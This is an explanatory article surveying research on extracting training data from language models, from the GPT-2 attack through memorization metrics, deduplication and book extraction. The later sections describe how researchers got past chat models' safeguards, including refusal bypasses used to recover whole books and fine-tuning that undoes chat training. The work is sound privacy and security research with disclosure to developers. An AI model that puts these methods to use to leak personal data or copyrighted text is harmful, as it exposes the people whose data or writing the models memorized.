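# Training data extraction attacks on language models

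## The 2021 attack on GPT-2 and how it worked

A training data extraction attack recovers passages of a language model's training text by querying the model. The attacker doesn't have a copy of the training data and can't see the model's internals. They send prompts, collect the output, and work out which parts are copied from the training text. The danger is obvious for a model trained on private emails, but ordinary web text also contains phone numbers, leaked chat logs and whole copyrighted files.

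Twelve researchers at Google, OpenAI, Apple and several American universities carried out the first such attack on a full-size public model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) extracted about 600 verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Some passages contained private individuals' contact details. The conference version appeared in August 2021, so later papers cite the work under either year.

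### Perplexity, overfitting and a mistaken inference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. After "Mary had a little", "lamb" normally gets most of the probability. Carlini (2020) notes in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* that a model might predict "wombat" instead if a training document repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times. To generate text, software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again.

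The same probabilities can score a text that already exists. The usual score is perplexity, which for a passage of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{P} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

or one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Take a passage of four tokens. If the model gave each of them probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11; if it gave each of them 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Three tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.1 come to about 1.9, so a single bad miss already costs a fair amount. Low perplexity means that the model found the text likely.

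Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss on the training text. The average loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers measure the loss on test text held back from training as well. A model overfits when its loss is much lower on the training text than on the test text, which suggests that it has stored particular examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

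Overfitting is enough to give an adversary an advantage at membership inference, which means judging whether a given text was in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, using a game in which a coin flip decides whether the adversary receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The adversary, who has access to the model, has to tell which it received.

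Large language models learn from so much text, often in a single pass, that their training and test losses nearly coincide. Many people took this to mean that the models could not have memorized any particular text. For example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, discussed a GPT-2 website in its *USPTO Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020). It judged that when a tool had learned from many works, the copying from any one of them was "at most, de minimis", or too slight to matter legally. OpenAI made a similar argument to the USPTO, according to *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021).

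This reasoning is invalid because overfitting can cause leaks without being their only cause. Yeom and colleagues had themselves proved that leaks can occur without overfitting. But their proof relied on a training algorithm that an attacker had tampered with, so one could reasonably doubt that an untampered algorithm would behave the same way.

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018, published 2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues tested whether models memorize secrets during ordinary training. They planted made-up secrets, called canaries, in training data and checked whether the finished model favoured them over equally plausible alternatives. In one trial they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model until its loss on held-out text was lowest. When they typed the opening words and the first three digits, the model completed the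 number. In another trial, the model rated a planted nine-digit number as the most likely of all billion possibilities. Memorization peaked when test loss was lowest, before overtraining began, and standard remedies for overfitting left the canaries extractable. The group also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number that appeared in those emails.

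However, these models were small, and the researchers knew the format of the secret they were looking for. Nobody had yet shown that an outsider could extract training text from a large, publicly available model without knowing what to look for.

### Definitions, target and precautions

Every language model memorizes something, if only how to spell. Carlini and colleagues wanted a definition that would pick out the worrying cases, and theirs has two parts. A string $s$ of length $N$ is *extractable* from a model $f$ if there is some prefix $c$ for which $s$ is the most likely continuation of that length:

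$$s \leftarrow \underset{s' :\, |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f(s' \mid c).$$

Nobody can search through all possible continuations, so in practice an ordinary method of generating text replaces the maximum. An extractable string is *k-eidetic memorized* if it appears in at most $k$ training examples. "Eidetic" alludes to photographic memory, since recall is more striking when $k$ is smaller.

For GPT-2, one training example is one web page, so a string that appears 300 times on a single page still counts as $k = 1$.

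The researchers concede in a footnote that the first part of the definition is too broad. Many models will correctly repeat a sentence when prompted to, which makes every string extractable, including strings that nobody had written before. Taken literally, the definition even counts such a new string as k-eidetic memorized, since it appears in zero documents, which is "at most $k$". Ruling out prompts that contain the target does not solve the problem, because a prompt can ask for a lower-case version of some other text. In practice, the researchers avoided the problem by using only short prefixes, ten tokens at most in the main experiment, which are too short to contain a 256-token answer. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, later judged the k-eidetic notion useful for this kind of search but less useful for tightly bounding how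 much a model has memorized.

The attacker in the GPT-2 paper can generate text from the model and see the probability it assigns to any text, but cannot see its weights or internal activations. OpenAI was already offering this kind of black-box access to GPT-3, the successor model. The attack tries to extract any training text it can, rather than specific information such as a chosen person's phone number.

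GPT-2 was a suitable target for two reasons. The model and the web pages it was trained on were public, so the attack would expose no secrets. But OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, 40 GB of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the researchers could not accidentally tune their method to it.

Public data can still cause harm when it appears outside its original context. Someone who posts a phone number on a software project's page has agreed only to calls about the software, not to having a chatbot reveal the number to strangers. The researchers masked the personal details they printed, got permission from the person whose details the paper uses as an example, and disclosed their findings to OpenAI, where two of the co-authors worked.

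### From 600,000 samples to 1,800 candidates

The attack generates many text samples and then guesses which are copied from the training data. A naive first version showed that both stages needed improvement. The researchers started GPT-2 from an empty prompt, drew 200,000 samples and read those with the lowest perplexity. They found copied text, including the full MIT software licence, but apparently only material that occurs many times on the web. Several hundred samples were duplicates of one document, the user guidelines of a streaming site called Vaughn Live. Most of the false positives repeated the same phrase over and over, and GPT-2 wrongly assigns high probability to such text.

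For the full attack they drew 200,000 samples by each of three methods, every sample 256 tokens long:

- **Top-n sampling** starts from the empty prompt and at each step picks among the 40 likeliest tokens, in proportion to their probabilities.
- **Decaying temperature** also starts from nothing, but divides the model's raw scores by a number $t$ before turning them into probabilities. At $t = 10$ the probabilities are nearly flat and the openings are odd and varied. Over the first 20 tokens $t$ falls to 1, because a high temperature would keep knocking the output off any memorized passage it had hit upon.
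- **Internet prompts** start from 5 to 10 tokens of real web text and continue with top-n sampling.

A few of the web pages used for prompts may also be in GPT-2's training data, so a prompt could contain part of the text the attack is meant to extract. The researchers collected the pages differently from OpenAI and argued that such short prompts reveal little of that text.

The attack then ranked the generated samples by each of six measures. The first is plain perplexity. Another is the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window, which catches a memorized stretch inside otherwise new text. The other four are comparisons, and they found most of the memorized text.

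Low perplexity alone does not show that the model memorized a passage, because any model trained on English might have predicted it. The numbers from 1 to 100 score low, and so does "I love you" repeated forty times. The attack therefore needs a second measure that also gives low scores to such predictable text, but not to rare passages the model has memorized.

One way the attack ranked samples was to compare GPT-2's perplexity on each sample with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. Forty copies of "I love you" compress to almost nothing, so GPT-2's low perplexity on them is unsurprising and the sample ranks low. A random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits compresses much less because it has no repeated phrases. If GPT-2 still gives the whole identifier high probability, by far the best explanation is that the identifier was in the training data.

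A smaller GPT-2 serves the same purpose. The researchers used versions with roughly 120 million and 340 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. These were trained on the same pages and learned much the same counting and clichés, but the researchers conjectured that they had less capacity to memorize one-off passages. The ranking therefore favors text that is likely under the large model but not the smaller one. A second model trained on different data would have been ideal, but the smaller GPT-2 was a convenient substitute. The filter is imperfect because a larger model also predicts ordinary text better, so some high-ranking samples will be ordinary text. The last comparison is between a sample and its own lower-case version, on the theory that memorized text becomes much less likely when its capitals are changed.

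Combining three sampling methods with six measures produced 18 ranked lists. The researchers removed near-duplicates and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list, favoring the highest ranks (half came from the top 250). One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 candidates and counted it as memorized only if a non-trivial stretch matched a page exactly. The researchers also sent all 1,800 to GPT-2's creators at OpenAI, who checked them against the original training data.

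### What came out

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 (33.5%) contained memorized text. The rate varied widely by method. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates from each combination were memorized. The bottom row counts each sample once, even if several measures picked it.

| Ranking measure | Top-n | Decaying temperature | Internet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
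| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Best 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Distinct samples, all measures | 191 | 140 | 273 |

Ranking samples by perplexity alone gave hit rates between 3% and 39%. The best combination, web prompts ranked against zlib, reached 67%. However, the zlib ranking mostly found widely copied text such as headlines and licences, and only one random-looking string. The comparisons with the small and medium models found 13 and 10 such strings. An attacker looking for passwords would therefore do better with one of these comparisons, despite their lower hit rates.

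Most of the extracted samples were mundane, including 109 of news, 79 of log files and error reports, and 54 of licences and similar notices. But 46 samples named individuals outside any news story, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. The researchers also recovered six usernames from a chat log that appeared in exactly one training document. In one sample, GPT-2 attributed a real murder to someone who had been the victim of an unrelated murder. This false claim is not k-eidetic memorization, because no training document contained it, but it may well be worse for the people concerned than an exact copy.

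The paper's most quoted finding is that some of the extracted strings occur in just one training document. The nine examples it highlights are random sequences of 10 to 87 characters, each occurring between 10 and 311 times within its document. Carlini notes that most of the personal data found in only one document was also repeated there. OpenAI also made about 12 passes over the whole dataset during training, so ten copies amount to about 120 exposures. Appearing in one document therefore does not mean being seen once. The attack shows that rarity on the web does not protect text from extraction, but it gives little reason to think that GPT-2 memorized phone numbers it was exposed to only once. The paper's separate test of repetition and model size supports the same conclusion.

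### Why 604 is a floor, and what averages hide

Set against all 600,000 samples, 604 is 0.1%. That figure treats the 598,200 samples nobody inspected as if they contained no copies at all, which is surely false. It also counts each text once, whereas the naive trial produced the Vaughn Live guidelines several hundred times. (Nor can the 33.5% be applied to the whole pile, since the 1,800 candidates were the most suspicious samples available.)

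The prompts were also crude. With simple decoding, GPT-2 continues "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but the prompt "pi is 3.14159" yields 799. GPT-2 could not reliably reproduce any of the 273 samples found through web prompts when given the original prompt, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text that preceded the memorized part. The model has presumably memorized many other passages that it would output only for prompts nobody tried.

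In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) later removed the need to check outputs by hand. They ran the same style of attack on nine open models whose training data is public, so a program could look up every output. In a billion tokens from each model, they found between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings from the training data, and concluded that the older attack had been succeeding far more often than anyone could verify. The raw counts overstate the increase over GPT-2, because one long sample can contain many such strings and the models generated more text. The share of output is a safer comparison. By this test, between 0.16% and 1.4% of what these models generated was memorized, compared with at least 0.1% of samples for GPT-2.

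A model with nearly equal training and test loss can still leak training data because both losses are averages. In a hypothetical case, a model has a loss of 3 on test text and on almost all of a million training passages, but a loss of 0.1 on 1,000 passages that it has memorized. Its average training loss is then about 2.997, a tenth of a percent below the test loss. No developer would notice such a gap, yet the 1,000 memorized passages are open to extraction. Carlini and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a few training examples have abnormally low loss but barely affect the average. They left open why the model memorized those examples and not others, and Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues were still investigating the causes in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025).

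GPT-2 is an imperfect counterexample to the argument that a model trained in a single pass over its data won't overfit and so won't memorize. Its training loss was about 10% below its test loss, a small but real gap, and it made twelve passes through the data. But the researchers also looked through 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger, and found at least one memorized training example, even though the samples weren't generated as part of an attack.

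## How much models memorize, and how to tell memory from prediction

The GPT-2 attack did not show how often a passage must occur in the training data, or how large a model must be, before the model memorizes it. Carlini and colleagues first tested this on a page from GPT-2's training data that listed links to Reddit threads, many of them more than once. They prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the opening that the links shared, generated 10,000 continuations from each, and checked which links the models reproduced exactly.

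Of the 13 links the paper reports, the full-size model produced all ten that occurred at least 33 times and none of the other three, which occurred 17, 17 and 8 times. The medium model produced four of the ten (described as half in the paper's text), and the small model produced none. The researchers then supplied the six random characters that begin each link's ending and used a search that keeps several candidate continuations at once. With this help, the medium model produced four more links, and the small model produced one, which occurred 359 times.

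All of these links were in a single document, but GPT-2 made about a dozen training passes, so 33 occurrences amount to roughly 400 exposures. The main attack also recovered a random string that occurred only ten times, so 33 is not a general threshold. Results from thirteen links on one page suggest that model size and repetition matter, but are too limited to measure how much.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

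The standard test of how much a model has memorized is *discoverable extraction*, which researchers can run on thousands of passages. They split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, usually 50 tokens each, and prompt the model with the prefix. The extraction succeeds if the model produces the suffix exactly. Most studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a given prompt always yields the same output. Because the test requires access to the training data, it measures what a very well-informed attacker could extract, which is usually more than a real attacker would find.

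Carlini and colleagues applied it in 2022 to GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB. Testing all of it would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew a sample. Because a uniform sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, they built their main sample by grouping passages by how often they were repeated and taking 1,000 from each group at each of ten lengths, about 500,000 in all. They then prompted the models to produce the last 50 tokens of each passage.

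The share of passages that a model completed rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Each doubling of the number of copies also raised the share by a roughly constant amount. Longer prompts helped too, and the largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

A larger model also predicts ordinary text better, which could explain the size effect without any memorization. To check, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones.

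These percentages come from a sample that contains a disproportionate amount of repeated text. On passages drawn uniformly from the Pile, with 950 tokens of context, the largest model completed 7% of them, the smallest 4%, and GPT-2 2%. The researchers concluded that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the dataset.

The exact slopes differ in other models. In the T5 family, which learns by filling in blanks, larger models again memorized more, but the effect of repetition was erratic. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than those with 159 to 196, because most of the passages in the first group were mainly whitespace. In the OPT family, the trends had the same shape but were far weaker, and a model with 66 billion parameters completed less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data and changed the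 mix of sources, and the researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

Later work also found that extraction increases with model size and repetition. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tested the Pythia models on 10,000 Enron emails from their training data. Greedy decoding recovered 0.76% of the suffixes from the model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3% at 2.8 billion and 3.07% at 12 billion. Phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data were also easier to extract.

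### Removing duplicates

Repetition is the only one of the three factors that a developer can change without making the model worse. Web datasets contain a lot of repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 61,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text that its makers had already deduplicated.

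"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" tests two filters for repeated text. One deletes repeated runs of at least 50 tokens, and the other deletes documents that nearly match another document. Models of GPT-2's size, trained separately on the original data and on each cleaned version, each generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. For the model trained for one pass over the original data, 1.93% of output tokens belonged to stretches of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.19% with the near-match filter and 0.14% with the exact filter. The models trained on cleaned data predicted unseen text about as well as the model trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

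Deduplication greatly reduces copying because models reproduce repeated text disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If output mirrored the data, the ratio would be ten. Doubling the number of training passes roughly tripled the expected copying. A model trained on deduplicated data produced about 68,000 distinct 400-character training sequences in a million samples, compared with about 1.43 million for a model trained on the original data.

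Kandpal and colleagues also tested the rankings that the 2021 GPT-2 attack used to pick out copied samples. For text that occurred only once in the training data, the rankings did little better than chance overall. The attack therefore relied heavily on repetition in the training data, both to generate copies and to recognize them.

Some training text can still be extracted after deduplication. Carlini and colleagues tested models from the same deduplication experiment and found that the exact filter had cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies, but had not reduced it for those with more than about 100. They suspected that the filter had missed near-copies. Such filters can also miss repeated personal details. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so if one appeared on twenty differently worded pages, the exact filter would leave all twenty copies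 in place.

### More than one attempt

Greedy decoding produces only one output for a given prompt, so a single token can make it miss a training passage. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the first 36 tokens of a training suffix were each the model's most likely token, but the next was its second most likely. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the passage. Under ordinary random sampling, restricted to the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

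*Probabilistic extraction* measures this chance directly. For a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $k$ tokens, the probability of producing the suffix exactly is

$$p = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Nobody has to generate anything to compute it. The researcher runs the model once over the full passage, reads off the probability of each actual token, and multiplies. If someone then queries the model $n$ times independently, the chance of getting the suffix at least once is

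$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p = 0.001$, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after about 3,000. For a 50-token suffix, even this small $p$ means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 87%.

For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the Enron suffixes, while unlimited sampling could reach about 9%. For the 12-billion model, the figures were 3.07% and 16%. However, greedy decoding can overstate how much someone could extract with only a few queries. With the 2.8-billion model, sampling took more than 17 queries per passage to match the greedy rate, counting only passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction.

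Under this formula, an attack succeeds if the right text is among the $n$ outputs, but the attacker still has to recognize it. That is easy for a credit card number, which can be checked, and harder for a paragraph of somebody's email.

Requiring an exact match also misses near-verbatim copies, which differ from the original by a few tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B reproduces exactly with probability 14%. Including two near-verbatim versions raises the total probability to 36%. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, counting such versions increased the extractable share of a sample of Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

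### Whole books in open-weight models

These rates are averages over many documents, but an author wants to know about one book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, used the first half of each window as the prefix, and computed the probability that the model would generate the second half, the suffix. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

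The table gives coverage at two thresholds for the first *Harry Potter* novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel. All three models had both books in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
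| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and of Orwell's *1984*. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire book, with no randomness in the decoding. Yet it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the same collection of nearly 200,000 books, and coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. (Half of these 200 were a random draw. The researchers picked the rest by hand and included popular titles on purpose, so the sample probably overstates how common heavy memorization is.)

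The earlier findings that larger models memorize more and that longer prefixes reveal more hold only loosely for a single book. Llama 3.1 70B memorized much more of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* than Llama 3.1 8B did, and longer prefixes, up to 800 tokens, revealed more memorized text in both. But the gains levelled off, and some passages could not be extracted at any prefix length tested. For *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia model had higher coverage at the 50% threshold than Llama 3.1 70B.

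Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%. To test whether a model might reach that level by chance, they ran Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training ended. With the standard 50-token prefix, no suffix reached even $10^{-15}$, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very conservative, and the coverage figures are more likely too low than too high.

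### Completing text that was never in the data

Some researchers dispute that an exact completion is evidence of training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models completed exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models on what remained. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

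This result is less damaging than it looks, because many of the deleted sequences survived in near-copies or in shorter overlapping pieces, and others followed simple patterns, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same experiment on the open model OLMo-2-1B, reports that licences were especially common among the sequences the model completed. Such texts circulate in many slightly different versions. When Liu and colleagues used a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share of surviving completions fell to about 1%.

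In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to complete a chosen text without showing it any run of tokens longer than a set limit. One method was to train on many short, overlapping fragments, though they point out that preparing the fragments requires having the text. The experiment challenges the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as training data only if the dataset contains a run of its tokens of a given length. They are right that a completion does not prove that a particular file was in the dataset.

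In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) challenge the broader conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. They attribute this conclusion to Liu and colleagues and to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) in *How much do language models memorize?*. In their view, both papers treat text as unseen even though the models had trained on near-copies of it. They also criticize studies that make the opposite error by counting matches too short to distinguish memory from prediction.

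Their remedy for both errors is a *matched comparison*: run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorization only for passages that score higher than that text. For example, when given the prompt "repeat after me", which was also a problem for the 2021 definition of extraction, the chat version of OLMo 2 32B correctly repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages written later. Because the two rates are nearly equal, this test provides no evidence of memorization.

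To make the comparison precise, the researchers score $N$ unseen passages $W_1,\dots,W_N$ and compute, for each candidate passage $s$,

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1+\left|\{i : \mathrm{score}(W_i) \ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}\right|}{N+1}.$$

A small value means that hardly any unseen passages scored as high as the candidate. With 5,000 unseen passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 0.1%, the candidate must score above the fifth-highest of them. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the unseen passages are comparable to the candidates. If they are harder to predict for reasons other than memorization, such as subject or style, the test will wrongly classify predictable candidates as memorized.

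The Wikipedia test compared 5,000 passages from entries in OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given a 50-token prompt, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so prediction accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% is too high, because it came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

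The longer test detected more memorization when the researchers used exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding and held false positives to about 0.1%. They could then attribute 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes to memory but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though greedy decoding had reproduced 0.74% of the longer suffixes and 7.54% of the shorter ones. A 10-token suffix needed a probability above 95% to qualify, because unseen text often scored nearly as high. A 50-token suffix needed a probability of only about one in 100,000.

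This answers the claim that models complete long passages by luck or general skill, but it doesn't show where they learned the passages. In the earlier books study, Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, completed several passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those passages were quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very likely seen elsewhere.

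To measure how much of a single book Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, Cooper and colleagues paired a book from its training data with a later book by the same author. They matched Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed the later book's quotations from older sources, then used its highest remaining score as the threshold for counting text in the earlier book as memorized. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, and practically nothing of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*. A threshold taken from one comparison book has no guaranteed error rate, but making it 100,000 times stricter still left 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* above it.

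The threshold for that book was only $10^{-21}$, however. A passage with that probability would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage extractable only if it both passes the matched comparison and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of queries. With a budget of 100,000 queries for each passage and a 95% chance of success, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five tokens could differ.

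## Extraction from deployed chat models, and the defences against it

Most of the models discussed so far are base models, which continue whatever text they receive. The public mostly uses chat models, which developers make by training a base model further on example conversations and on human ratings of its answers. Extraction is harder from chat models for two reasons. The service wraps each message in a dialogue format, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. The further training also teaches the model to decline some requests, which can include requests to reproduce its training data.

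In 2023 chat models seemed to resist training data extraction. Nasr and colleagues adapted the GPT-2 attack to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that matched known web text, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations. When the researchers asked the chat model to continue a sentence about the BBC that it had memorized, it replied that they had not given it complete information.

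### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

The researchers then found an unusual prompt that made the model stop responding like a chatbot and start producing output that resembled raw web text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed another way to recognize copies. They merged four public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte corpus and indexed it so that a program could look up any string. An output counted as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the corpus. To choose that length, they compared the corpus with news articles written after its creation. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe. The corpus missed many copies. Of 494 outputs that the researchers also checked by hand with Google, 150 were on the web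 but only 70 were in the corpus.

Queries costing $200 recovered more than 10,000 unique training passages. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included paragraphs from novels, complete poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. The model produced copied text about 150 times as often under this attack as under the earlier one.

Some passages contained personal data, such as an email signature with its owner's contact details. The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and found that 16.9% contained memorized personal information. When an output appeared to contain such information, it was real in 85.8% of cases and invented in the rest. Both percentages describe outputs of the attack, so they don't measure how often an ordinary conversation would reveal someone's personal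 information.

The researchers then prompted the chat model in the ordinary way with the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the instruct model. The chat model had already produced all of these passages, so chat training had changed when it reproduces memorized text without removing that text from its weights.

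Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate it. The attack didn't work on any other production model they tried. After it was blocked, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) presented two more attacks in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*. These attacks undo chat training, and the researchers used them to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar models.

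### Whole books from production models

Those passages were mostly short. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover entire books from four production models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book, asked for an exact continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with this plain request, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards.

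An output of tens of thousands of words will never match a book perfectly, so the researchers measured *near-verbatim recall*. A program finds the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order. It joins runs separated by at most two words and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. If $m$ is the number of matching words left and $|B|$ is the length of the book, the recall is

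$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}.$$

If a model asked for a 10,000-word story produces matching blocks of 3,000 and 1,500 words, its recall is 45%. Isolated 50-word matches elsewhere do not count. The measure also ignores passages that appear in the wrong order, so it tends to understate how much the model reproduced.

The table shows the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The cost covers the repeated requests for more text but not the work of bypassing safeguards.

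| Model | Safeguards bypassed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly complete copies of *1984* and two public-domain books, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the experiments, however, recovered 10% or less of the book, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models got past the first step.

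The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each one and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more persistent procedure that supplied more of the book's text extracted more from the model. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the rest of the book.

When the researchers' 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already unavailable in Anthropic's chat interface by then. Newer models have since replaced all four, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of extracting books from their successors.

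### Fine-tuning and a disputed 90%

Some developers let customers fine-tune a production model, or train it further on their own examples, which can bring back text that chat training had suppressed. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words of any of the books. Afterwards, the longest copied run from any of the models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text by more than 30 other authors.

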